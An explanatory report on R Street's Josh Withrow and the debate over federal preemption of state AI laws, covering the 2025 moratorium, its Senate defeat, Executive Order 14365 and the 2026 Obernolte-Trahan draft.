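# Josh Withrow on federal preemption of state AI laws and the 2025 moratorium

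## Who Josh Withrow is and what federal preemption means

Josh Withrow is a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., that favors free markets and limited government. His usual subjects are antitrust, online speech and the regulation of technology companies. In June 2026 he and a colleague took a position on whether federal law should displace the laws that American states are passing on artificial intelligence, a question Congress had debated for more than a year. Lawyers call this displacement federal preemption.

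R Street supports preemption and wants Congress to adopt a national framework, meaning a federal statute that sets AI rules for the whole country and replaces some or all state rules. The states have moved faster than Congress. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a New York University count that forty-one states passed 107 laws relating directly to AI in 2024. Most were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children. Supporters of preemption call the result a patchwork, meaning many differing state laws that one company must obey at once. In 2025 their allies in Congress proposed a moratorium on state enforcement of AI-specific laws, initially proposed to last ten years, but the Senate rejected it.

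### Withrow's career and published record

Withrow joined R Street in February 2022, according to a Politico Playbook newsletter item that the institute reposted as *Josh Withrow is joining the R Street Institute* (2022). He had been director of technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, the research arm of a group that campaigns for lower taxes, and before that a senior policy analyst at FreedomWorks, a conservative and libertarian advocacy organization. His degrees are in classics, history and medieval studies. According to the biography on R Street's *Josh Withrow* page, he works on antitrust and other legislation and regulation affecting the tech sector, and aims to promote free markets as the better route to competition and innovation.

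His solo work fits that description. In February 2025 he submitted testimony to a New Hampshire House committee against HB 293, a bill on content restrictions for devices. The R Street Institute lists this among its testimony on online content. On 30 November 2026, in *R Street Institute Comments to FTC on ANPRM Impersonation*, Withrow (2026) supported the Federal Trade Commission's pursuit of impersonation scams but opposed holding online platforms liable for fraudulent advertisements they merely host. He based his opposition on the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from most liability for what other people post.

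Of the pieces Withrow is known to have written alone, the R Street Institute's October 2026 commentary *Consumers May Emerge as Collateral Damage when Lawmakers Target Algorithmic Pricing* comes closest to the subject of state AI laws. It discusses "surveillance pricing", the critics' name for using personal data to set individual prices. Connecticut had banned the practice, New Jersey and Maryland had banned it for grocery retailers and food delivery, and New York had required companies to disclose it. Withrow objected that lawmakers were using loosely defined terms to prevent abuses that were so far "more imaginary than real". He also endorsed the reasoning of Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had vetoed a similar bill for fear that it would discourage legitimate discounts. These objections are to what the laws require, and a person can hold them without believing that Congress should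 preempt state laws on the subject.

Withrow's only known signed work on the preemption of state AI laws is *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), a short R Street Institute commentary he wrote with Adam Thierer. The commentary, dated 11 June 2026, argues against a rumored bargain in Congress. Withrow has no known solo articles, testimony or press quotations on the subject.

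Withrow has also spoken on related questions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, has a speaker page, *Josh Withrow*, that lists him on an October 2024 panel about conservatives who would use government power against technology companies. The page also lists a webinar on 16 June 2026, five days after the article with Thierer. ITIF's announcement, *How to Protect Kids From Chatbots Without Bans* (2026), said the webinar was about new chatbot safety bills in Congress.

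### Adam Thierer's role at R Street

Thierer, a resident senior fellow on the same team, leads R Street's work on AI preemption. In *Testimony In Opposition to LB 642* (2025), he opposed a Nebraska bill on AI and consumer protection. Testifying that September at the House hearing “AI at a Crossroads”, he urged Congress to write a national framework promptly. He then supported an Ohio bill that would limit regulation of certain computing systems, in *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* (2026). R Street's support for the Ohio bill suggests that it objects more to new restrictions on AI than to state legislation itself.

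R Street's scholars still divided their subjects this way after the November 2026 elections. In the institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), seven of them each covered particular subjects. Thierer wrote about AI governance and the patchwork of state laws, while Withrow wrote about antitrust. Thierer's arguments are therefore good evidence of the institute's position but only indirect evidence of Withrow's.

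### How preemption works

Preemption is based on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law superior to state law. Congress must have the power to legislate on the subject, and supporters of preempting state AI laws point to the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. When someone challenges a state law as preempted, the court decides whether a valid federal statute displaces it, which can happen in three ways.

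Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly forbids certain state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have worked this way, as Frazier and Thierer explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). An older example is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Courts still have to decide which state laws an express clause covers. They sometimes apply a presumption against preemption, which assumes that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that purpose was clear. Frazier and Thierer note that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies to express clauses at all. If it does, vague wording in a preemption statute tends to leave state laws in force.

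Conflict preemption needs no such clause. It overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both that law and federal law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. An opinion piece, The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026), recommends this form because it removes only state laws that directly interfere with federal law and leaves states free to deal with whatever Congress has not resolved. This limits its usefulness to anyone who wants to free AI developers from state regulation, because a state law has nothing to conflict with where Congress has written no rule.

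Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so extensive that courts conclude Congress meant to occupy the whole subject. Federal law then preempts even state laws that are consistent with it. The fields tend to be smaller than the name suggests. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of nuclear power. Courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants and state laws motivated by fear of radiation, but many other state laws on those plants remained in force.

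### Floors, ceilings and empty space

Federal rules also differ in how much they let states add. A federal floor is a minimum that every state must respect and any state may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require higher pay. A federal ceiling is the most that a state may require. Congress often sets both at the same level, which makes the federal rule the only rule. Bullock cites federal law on medical devices, which does roughly this by banning any state requirement "different from" the federal one.

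Federal preemption often leaves states some role. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that when Congress set national rules for nutrition labels, it let states enforce them but not change them. State officials had feared weak federal standards and distant enforcement, but the federal rules were tough and the states could police them. In 1967, Congress overrode state rules on car emissions but allowed California, which had regulated first, to seek a waiver. Manufacturers found that they could manage with two standards.

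Whether a federal law simplifies compliance for a company operating nationally depends largely on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. Under a floor, the company must meet the federal minimum and every stricter state rule, so the law adds a requirement without removing the patchwork of state rules. In June 2026, Withrow and Thierer warned against "a new set of regulatory floors" on top of surviving state laws. A ceiling gives the company one standard, but if that standard is weak, a state cannot strengthen it for its own residents.

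Congress can replace state law with federal regulation, or it can block state law and put nothing in its place. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has typically replaced it. They add that the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field without a federal scheme that regulates private actors. The Court still allowed for deregulation, treating the Airline Deregulation Act as valid because it gave airlines a federal right to do business free of certain state controls.

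Frazier and Thierer reply that there are good precedents for blocking state rules without replacing them. They cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which forbade state rules that would keep firms out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. In both cases, they argue, Congress relied on existing law to deal with harms instead of creating a new regulatory regime. They say the same would hold for AI because generally applicable laws, which cover conduct whether or not AI is used, would stay in force, so a state could still prosecute fraud committed with a chatbot.

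Bullock agrees that deregulatory preemption can be wise and names the airline and internet tax statutes as examples, but he objects to breadth. Each of those laws removed a narrow, well-understood category of state rules after Congress had decided that no government should regulate there. The 1978 airline law, for example, left airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage to the states. The very broad preemption clauses he knows of, such as the one for medical devices, came with elaborate federal regulation. Bullock has the stronger historical argument. The telecommunications example is also weaker than Frazier and Thierer make it out to be, because the Federal Communications Commission kept regulating the industry after 1996, as R Street itself has complained.

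### The 2024 "learning period" proposal

The R Street Institute proposed its own version of a pause in 2024, a year before Congress took up the moratorium. Its *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* appeared shortly after Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, an excerpt from a news story, credits Thierer with proposing the idea on the institute's website. Thierer (2024), in *Testimony for the JEC Hearing on AI and Economic Growth*, presented it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June 2024. Nothing connects Withrow with writing the proposal.

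Under the proposal, Congress would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, forbid new licensing schemes, prevent open-ended liability for algorithms, and preempt state and local rules that interfered with a national market. The pause was meant to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow while policymakers learned which problems needed regulation. The proposal did not specify how many years it would last. Existing law on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property would continue to apply to AI, and governments could fill gaps where they found real harms.

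R Street also conceded that it would be hard to separate federal from state authority clearly, because AI affects almost every field. The proposal allowed exceptions for areas that states traditionally regulate, including education, insurance and law enforcement. If a national framework proved unworkable, states could coordinate through multistate compacts, which are formal agreements to follow common rules.

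The proposal drew on earlier federal laws, of which the Internet Tax Freedom Act is the most similar. Congress passed it in 1998 as a three-year ban on new state and local taxes on internet access and on "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. It renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The act restricted the states only on taxes, and they could still apply an ordinary sales tax that treated online and offline purchases alike. It gives the AI proposal a precedent for protecting a young industry with a pause, but it also shows that a temporary pause can become permanent.

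Another model, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, kept federal regulators from burdening the new business of carrying people into space. Because it restrained the federal government, it is a precedent for waiting before regulating but a weak one for overriding states. R Street also cited the Telecommunications Act, but complained that the Federal Communications Commission mostly ignored the act's instructions to hold back. None of these laws suspended state regulation of a technology used in nearly every industry.

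In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group in April that Congress would ideally preempt state barriers to AI commerce outright. He doubted that members could agree on what a federal framework should contain, so he offered the moratorium as a way around that difficulty. At a minimum, he wanted it to stop states from regulating the underlying power or capabilities of the most advanced models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. He also wanted Congress to consider limits on new laws against AI discrimination modeled on Colorado's.

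When the Senate rejected the moratorium in the summer of 2025, a news story traced the idea to the R Street Institute, which excerpted the story as *In dramatic reversal, Senate kills AI-law moratorium*. R Street's 2024 pause would have restrained federal regulators as well as the states, but the version that passed the House in May 2025 restrained only the states.

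## The 2025 moratorium on enforcing state AI laws

The moratorium was one subsection of H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", which carried much of President Trump's 2025 program on taxes, energy and immigration. Section 43201(c) of the House-passed text would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from the day the bill became law. Because the ban applied to enforcement, it would have suspended existing laws as well as new ones.

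The moratorium's definitions were broad. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That would have included calculating a credit score with ordinary statistics.

The simpler of the text's two exceptions spared any provision that carried a criminal penalty, so a state could still have enforced a criminal ban on AI-generated sexual images. *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that the House added this exception late, along with words limiting the moratorium to systems "entered into interstate commerce".

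The other exception had three conditions. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up procedures such as permits. The law could not impose requirements on an AI system's design, performance, data handling or liability, unless federal law imposed them or a generally applicable law imposed them equally on comparable systems without AI. Any fee had to be reasonable and the same as for those comparable systems.

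### How the ban would have applied to hiring software

Suppose an employer in Colorado scores job applicants with software that systematically marks down older people. The bill would have classed this software as an automated decision system. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required both the developer and the employer to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Because those duties applied only to AI and carried civil penalties, neither of the bill's exceptions would have covered them, and the moratorium would have stopped Colorado from enforcing them.

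Frazier and Thierer held that the moratorium would spare generally applicable laws, such as a law against age discrimination that applies to an employer whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. Its drafters probably intended this, since the text mentions generally applicable laws, but they worded it poorly. Frazier and Thierer list the conditions of the second exception as if meeting any one of them were enough, whereas the bill joins them with "and". Read literally, the exception protects only laws that promote AI, so it does not cover a law against age discrimination.

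A better defense of the discrimination law was that it did not "regulate" AI and so fell outside the ban. Frazier and Thierer note that courts might prefer this narrower reading of the ban under the presumption against preemption. This defense would likely have succeeded, but an employer facing a lawsuit would have had good reason to argue that the law did regulate AI.

### From the House to the Senate

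Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass such bills by simple majority, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium's main effect was to limit state authority. Supporters pointed to the $500 million that the same section gave the Department of Commerce to modernize its computer systems with AI. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214.

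Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to fit the Byrd rule. His version of 5 June dropped the direct ban, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). It offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which funds state broadband projects. States had to pause their AI regulations to be eligible. In R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*, an excerpt from a news story, Thierer says the change probably made the moratorium "more palatable under the Byrd rule". He considered reconciliation the realistic route, though not the preferable one, and wanted Congress to follow up with a federal framework.

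Axios (2025) reported on 23 June that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Senate's rules, had approved a text that called the moratorium a "temporary pause". By then the argument had moved to how much money a state would risk by keeping its AI laws. Cruz's committee said in a press release, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, that a state could turn down its share of the new $500 million and owe nothing. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that the text held the whole $42 billion BEAD program "hostage".

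A critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee website uses Utah to illustrate her concern. Utah had been allocated $317 million in BEAD funds and had a law requiring businesses to disclose when consumers were dealing with generative AI. According to the analysis, every state had to certify that it was complying with the pause, even if it took none of the new money, before it could commit BEAD funds to the broadband companies that would do the work. Cruz revised the text again, and the committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* said that the program would not affect "tech-neutral" laws such as consumer protection. When Axios published *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025) on 26 June, the two sides still disagreed about the money and about which laws the pause covered.

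According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed the provision from the start. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. The link to broadband money remained. Critics said the exemptions were weaker than they looked because the revised text still blocked laws that burdened the use of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that lawsuits over what counted as a burden could create a new patchwork.

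The R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote* quotes Thierer welcoming the compromise as "a much-needed measure". Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than a day after making it and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep the provision.

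### Why its supporters voted to remove it

Cruz himself voted for the amendment. The 99–1 vote is a poor measure of opposition to preemption, because once the compromise had failed, supporters of the moratorium had little to gain by voting to keep it. The Democrats and their allies held 47 Senate seats, so if they all voted to strike the provision, the four Republicans who openly opposed it were enough to make a majority.

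Keeping the provision would also have endangered the rest of the bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation described the AI language as a sticking point for conservative Republicans who otherwise wanted to vote for the president's legislation. The Senate then passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The House had passed the first version by one vote, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among the members who refused to support a final bill containing the moratorium.

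Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, which cites The Hill. He blamed "outside interests" for defeating a compromise that he said the president supported. Although it opposes a moratorium, the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, warned against reading the votes of 99 senators as near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws. It attributed the failure to how supporters had drafted the provision to satisfy the reconciliation rules. The vote shows that this provision could not survive in this bill, but not how many senators would support preemption in a separate one.

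### R Street's case and the count of 1,000 bills

Withrow is not known to have commented on the moratorium or its removal. Thierer made R Street's case for the moratorium, partly in work with Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas. Their main concern was a patchwork of state laws. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer wrote that more than 1,000 pending AI measures threatened innovators with "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". He predicted damage to investment, competition and the founding of new companies.

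Frazier and Thierer pointed to bills under consideration in New York and Illinois, each of which would require AI developers to file a different kind of report and undergo regular outside audits. Without estimating the costs, they argued that a large company could absorb them but that they would add up for smaller laboratories and startups, especially if more states followed. They also argued that AI services cross state lines and are therefore interstate commerce, which Congress has a duty to keep open, as it has done for trucking, banking and medical devices. They said existing law would protect the public in the meantime.

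The count of 1,000 bills is a weak measure of the patchwork, because only enacted laws impose compliance costs and sources describe the count differently. Frazier and Thierer describe it as the number of AI-related bills introduced in the United States in the first five months of 2025, "the vast majority" of them in the states, so it includes some federal bills. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* described about 1,000 bills as "enacted or pending". By the time of the Senate vote, Thierer was speaking of "over 1,000 AI-related laws".

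In 2024, 45 states considered nearly 700 AI bills, and only about 20 percent became law, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). That is roughly 140 laws, more than the New York University count of 107, probably because the two used different definitions of an AI law. If legislatures had passed the 1,000 bills of 2025 at the same rate, about 200 would have become law.

R Street's argument depends on how many of those laws bind private AI developers, a smaller number that Thierer did not provide. Many state laws regulate something else. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) praised Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and a North Dakota law against stalking people with AI-powered robots and drones. The North Dakota law is aimed at the stalker, so it does not require developers to change their products.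 Other bills make AI easier to use, and the moratorium included exceptions for such laws.

The argument about New York and Illinois does not depend on there being 1,000 bills. A single large state's law may force a company that offers one model nationwide to change the model, or at least its testing and documentation. Two or three such laws with different audit requirements could be a real burden on a small developer. This is a reason to preempt state rules on how companies build and test advanced models, which was the minimum Thierer had asked Congress for in April 2025, but it does not justify suspending Utah's disclosure rule or Tennessee's protection for singers.

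### The federalism objections and the replies

Opposition in the states crossed party lines. Inside Privacy reports that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states opposed the provision, while Blackburn puts the number of attorneys general at 37. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the governors' protest, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. MacKenzie's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium* describes a press conference where Republican legislators from Utah, South Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Montana asked Congress to remove the measure.

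Blackburn defended the states as testing grounds, writing that they can respond quickly to a new problem and that Congress can later adopt the best of their solutions as a national standard. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025) article, opponents of preemption similarly think AI is changing so fast that experimentation by states matters more than uniformity. They add that states already regulate many of the fields where AI is used, such as policing and education.

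Frazier and Thierer replied that states could go on experimenting with laws that do not single out AI. A state worried about biased lending software, for example, could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated lending decisions. That works for discrimination but not for a rule like Utah's, which requires that consumers be told they are dealing with AI and so has to mention AI. Thierer's warning against state laws with "extraterritorial effect" is a better reply. If New York's audit rules change a model that people use in Ohio, Ohioans are part of New York's experiment without having voted for it. The objection about state experimentation is therefore strongest for laws whose effects stay within the state, but the moratorium did not distinguish them from laws that affect other states.

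Opponents also warned of a regulatory vacuum. State lawmakers and enforcement officials saw the ban as cutting into their authority and their duty to constituents, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. In his essay for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Bullock called the moratorium unprecedented in its scope and in preempting state rules without an accompanying federal AI policy.

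Thierer again answered that existing law already covers AI. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which had told companies so in 2024. He and Frazier also cited Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Both sources are credible on this point because neither was an ally of the technology industry. Their statements show that AI would still have been subject to law under a moratorium, but not that existing law is sufficient. The confused wording of the exceptions also left some doubt about whether all existing law would have stayed enforceable. In addition, a discrimination lawsuit usually comes after the harm, whereas Colorado's law was meant to make companies look for bias beforehand.

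The constitutional objection relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote an open letter that legislators from Virginia, Connecticut, Colorado, Minnesota and New York also signed. They published a version of it in May as *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025). The text in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* warns of a precedent in which whichever party controls Washington "makes all the rules, all the time". In IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, the lawyer Omer Tene saw a tension between the moratorium and the anti-commandeering principle, which prevents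 Congress from giving orders to state governments.

Frazier and Thierer answered by citing Congress's power under the Commerce Clause, but *Murphy v. NCAA* limits how Congress may use that power against state legislatures. The House version was open to challenge on that ground because it simply prohibited states from enforcing their own AI laws.

Cruz's version avoided the problem by offering money, so his committee could call the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate". The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach conditions to grants, but in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it held that Congress had coerced the states by threatening their existing Medicaid funds if they refused to expand the program. The dispute over BEAD therefore mattered legally as well as politically. A state could easily refuse the new $500 million if nothing else was at stake. But if the pause also put at risk the broadband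 money that Utah and other states were already counting on, they could have argued coercion, although BEAD is a far smaller part of state budgets than Medicaid.

Many opponents did not trust Congress to act. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," Blackburn told the Senate before the vote. She listed bills on online privacy and AI imitations that it had failed to pass while states passed their own. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, quoted in the New York text of the open letter, complained that Congress had long neglected new harms to consumers and now wanted to stop the states from dealing with them.

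Frazier and Thierer pointed out that Congress could still pass AI laws at any time during the ten years, but this does not answer the complaint that Congress was unlikely to do so. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute in Florida, agreed that Congress had failed to lead on new technology. He denied that this made uncoordinated state action wise, and he urged state legislatures to hold back voluntarily. His advice would reduce the patchwork of state laws without preemption, but only if every large state held back.

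Blackburn objected to the moratorium's timing. She wanted states to keep their powers only until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation", and her first example of such legislation was her own Kids Online Safety Act.

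## Preemption efforts after the Senate vote

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months of the Senate's 99–1 vote. In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republicans in Congress were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill.

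Because the defense bill is not a reconciliation bill, the sponsors no longer had to present preemption as a budget measure, but they needed 60 Senate votes, including some from Democrats. Before the sponsors had published any text, Bullock guessed from the late timing that the measure might resemble the moratorium. The attempt failed in early December. LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who called the measure "a terrible provision" and wanted it kept out of the bill.

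### Executive Order 14365

A week later, Trump acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 with Cruz looking on (Roll Call, *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws*, 2025). The order left all state AI laws in force and directed federal agencies to act against them one at a time, whereas the moratorium would have made most of them unenforceable on the day the bill became law.

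The order requires the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should challenge. States with onerous laws would become ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid for building its broadband networks. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to develop a federal position on disclosure by AI developers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to develop one on deceptive practices. These positions might override state rules.

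R Street welcomed the order, which R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* presents as a way to "somewhat limit the damage" of 50 conflicting state policies. Thierer supported it too, but he had said that executive authority "can only be stretched so far" and that Congress would have to act, according to R Street Institute's *White House considers order to preempt state AI laws*, an excerpt from a November news story. In December he blamed the coming order on a "dysfunctional mess" in Congress, according to R Street Institute's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*. Withrow is not known to have commented on the order or on the defense-bill attempt.

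### Why a president cannot preempt state law alone

An executive order can override state law only if the president is using a power granted by the Constitution, a treaty or a federal statute, and a federal agency can do so only within the authority Congress has given it. Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An article in the National Law Review said the administration was trying to do by order what it had failed to do by legislation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts", according to MacKenzie's *President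 Signs Preemption Executive Order*.

The administration's best reply is that the order directs government lawyers to challenge particular state laws in court and does not itself declare any state law void. The lawyers would argue that those laws already violate the Constitution or conflict with existing federal law, and the president needs no new statute for that. Butler's objection is correct, but whether the lawsuits can succeed depends on the legal theories behind them.

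One theory for challenging state AI laws is the dormant commerce clause. Courts have inferred from the Commerce Clause that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or unduly burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. A state that imposed costly duties on AI developers elsewhere while exempting its own would probably lose such a case, but the best-known state AI laws do not do this. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI predicts that the laws named in the order, and the main state safety laws for the most advanced models, would likely survive.

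Supporters of preemption complain more often that one state's rules affect people in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to make in court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs. Nearly all the affected farms were outside California, but the Court held that effects beyond a state's borders do not by themselves make its law unconstitutional. Thierer's complaint about "extraterritorial effect" is therefore a better argument for Congress to legislate than for a judge to strike down a state law.

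The FTC proposed another theory in July 2026, when it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement. The statement holds that federal regulation implicitly overrides laws such as Colorado's where they conflict. This is ordinary conflict preemption, but the conflict is hard to identify. The administration argues that a state forces developers to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids, when it makes them alter a model's truthful output. But an employer whose hiring software marks down older applicants can correct the software or stop using it without deceiving anyone. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law at all.

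The FCC's position is even weaker. Butler argues in Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* that Congress gave the FCC power over specific kinds of communications providers, which do not include AI developers. He also doubts that the Commerce Department can attach an AI condition to broadband money that Congress has already appropriated. He reasons that if it could, Cruz would not have needed a bill to impose one. That inference is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write existing agency powers into law, but the order does not identify a statute that would allow the condition.

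Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. The lawsuits might have produced the first ruling, but the legislature rewrote the law before any court decided. Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, although Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, before Trump signed the order. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still treated a first court ruling on the task force's or the FTC's theories as something to watch for.

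### The coalition letter and the White House recommendations

On 28 January 2026 a group of organizations asked Congress to preempt some state AI laws, which the executive branch could not do. Their letter, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), calls for a "targeted federal approach that temporarily preempts certain state laws" specific to AI. States would keep their generally applicable laws and any AI laws outside the preempted group. R Street's web version does not name the signatories or connect Withrow with the letter.

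The signatories repeated the argument that compliance costs would hurt startups, again without an estimate, and warned that a few states could set standards for the whole country. They did not specify which laws Congress should preempt or for how long, so "targeted" and "temporary" could describe a narrow two-year pause or something close to the moratorium. Like the moratorium, their plan would block state laws first and leave Congress to write the national framework later.

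The White House sent Congress its own recommendations on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". These recommendations have no legal force. EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would both preempt state laws and regulate developers. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had favored stricter oversight of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released to collect comments before introducing a bill.

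The draft would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and generally applicable laws would remain in force. The moratorium would have lasted ten years, covered use as well as development, and imposed no federal duties in place of the state laws.

The federal duties would apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Each would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, and submit to audits by firms the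 center licenses. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. California, New York and Illinois already had frontier safety laws, but he argues that federal agencies could enforce such rules far better. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. The federal center could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. Bullock also points to xAI, which met California's disclosure requirement with a brief, general document. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for such documents, though he doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would prioritize this.

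Bullock nevertheless opposed the draft as written, because its preemption clause covers much more than those three state laws. The draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and pre-release testing of a model. No earlier preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to decide what it covers. Bullock expects them to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. The Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, as applied to slaughterhouses, because in practice it regulated how they operated.

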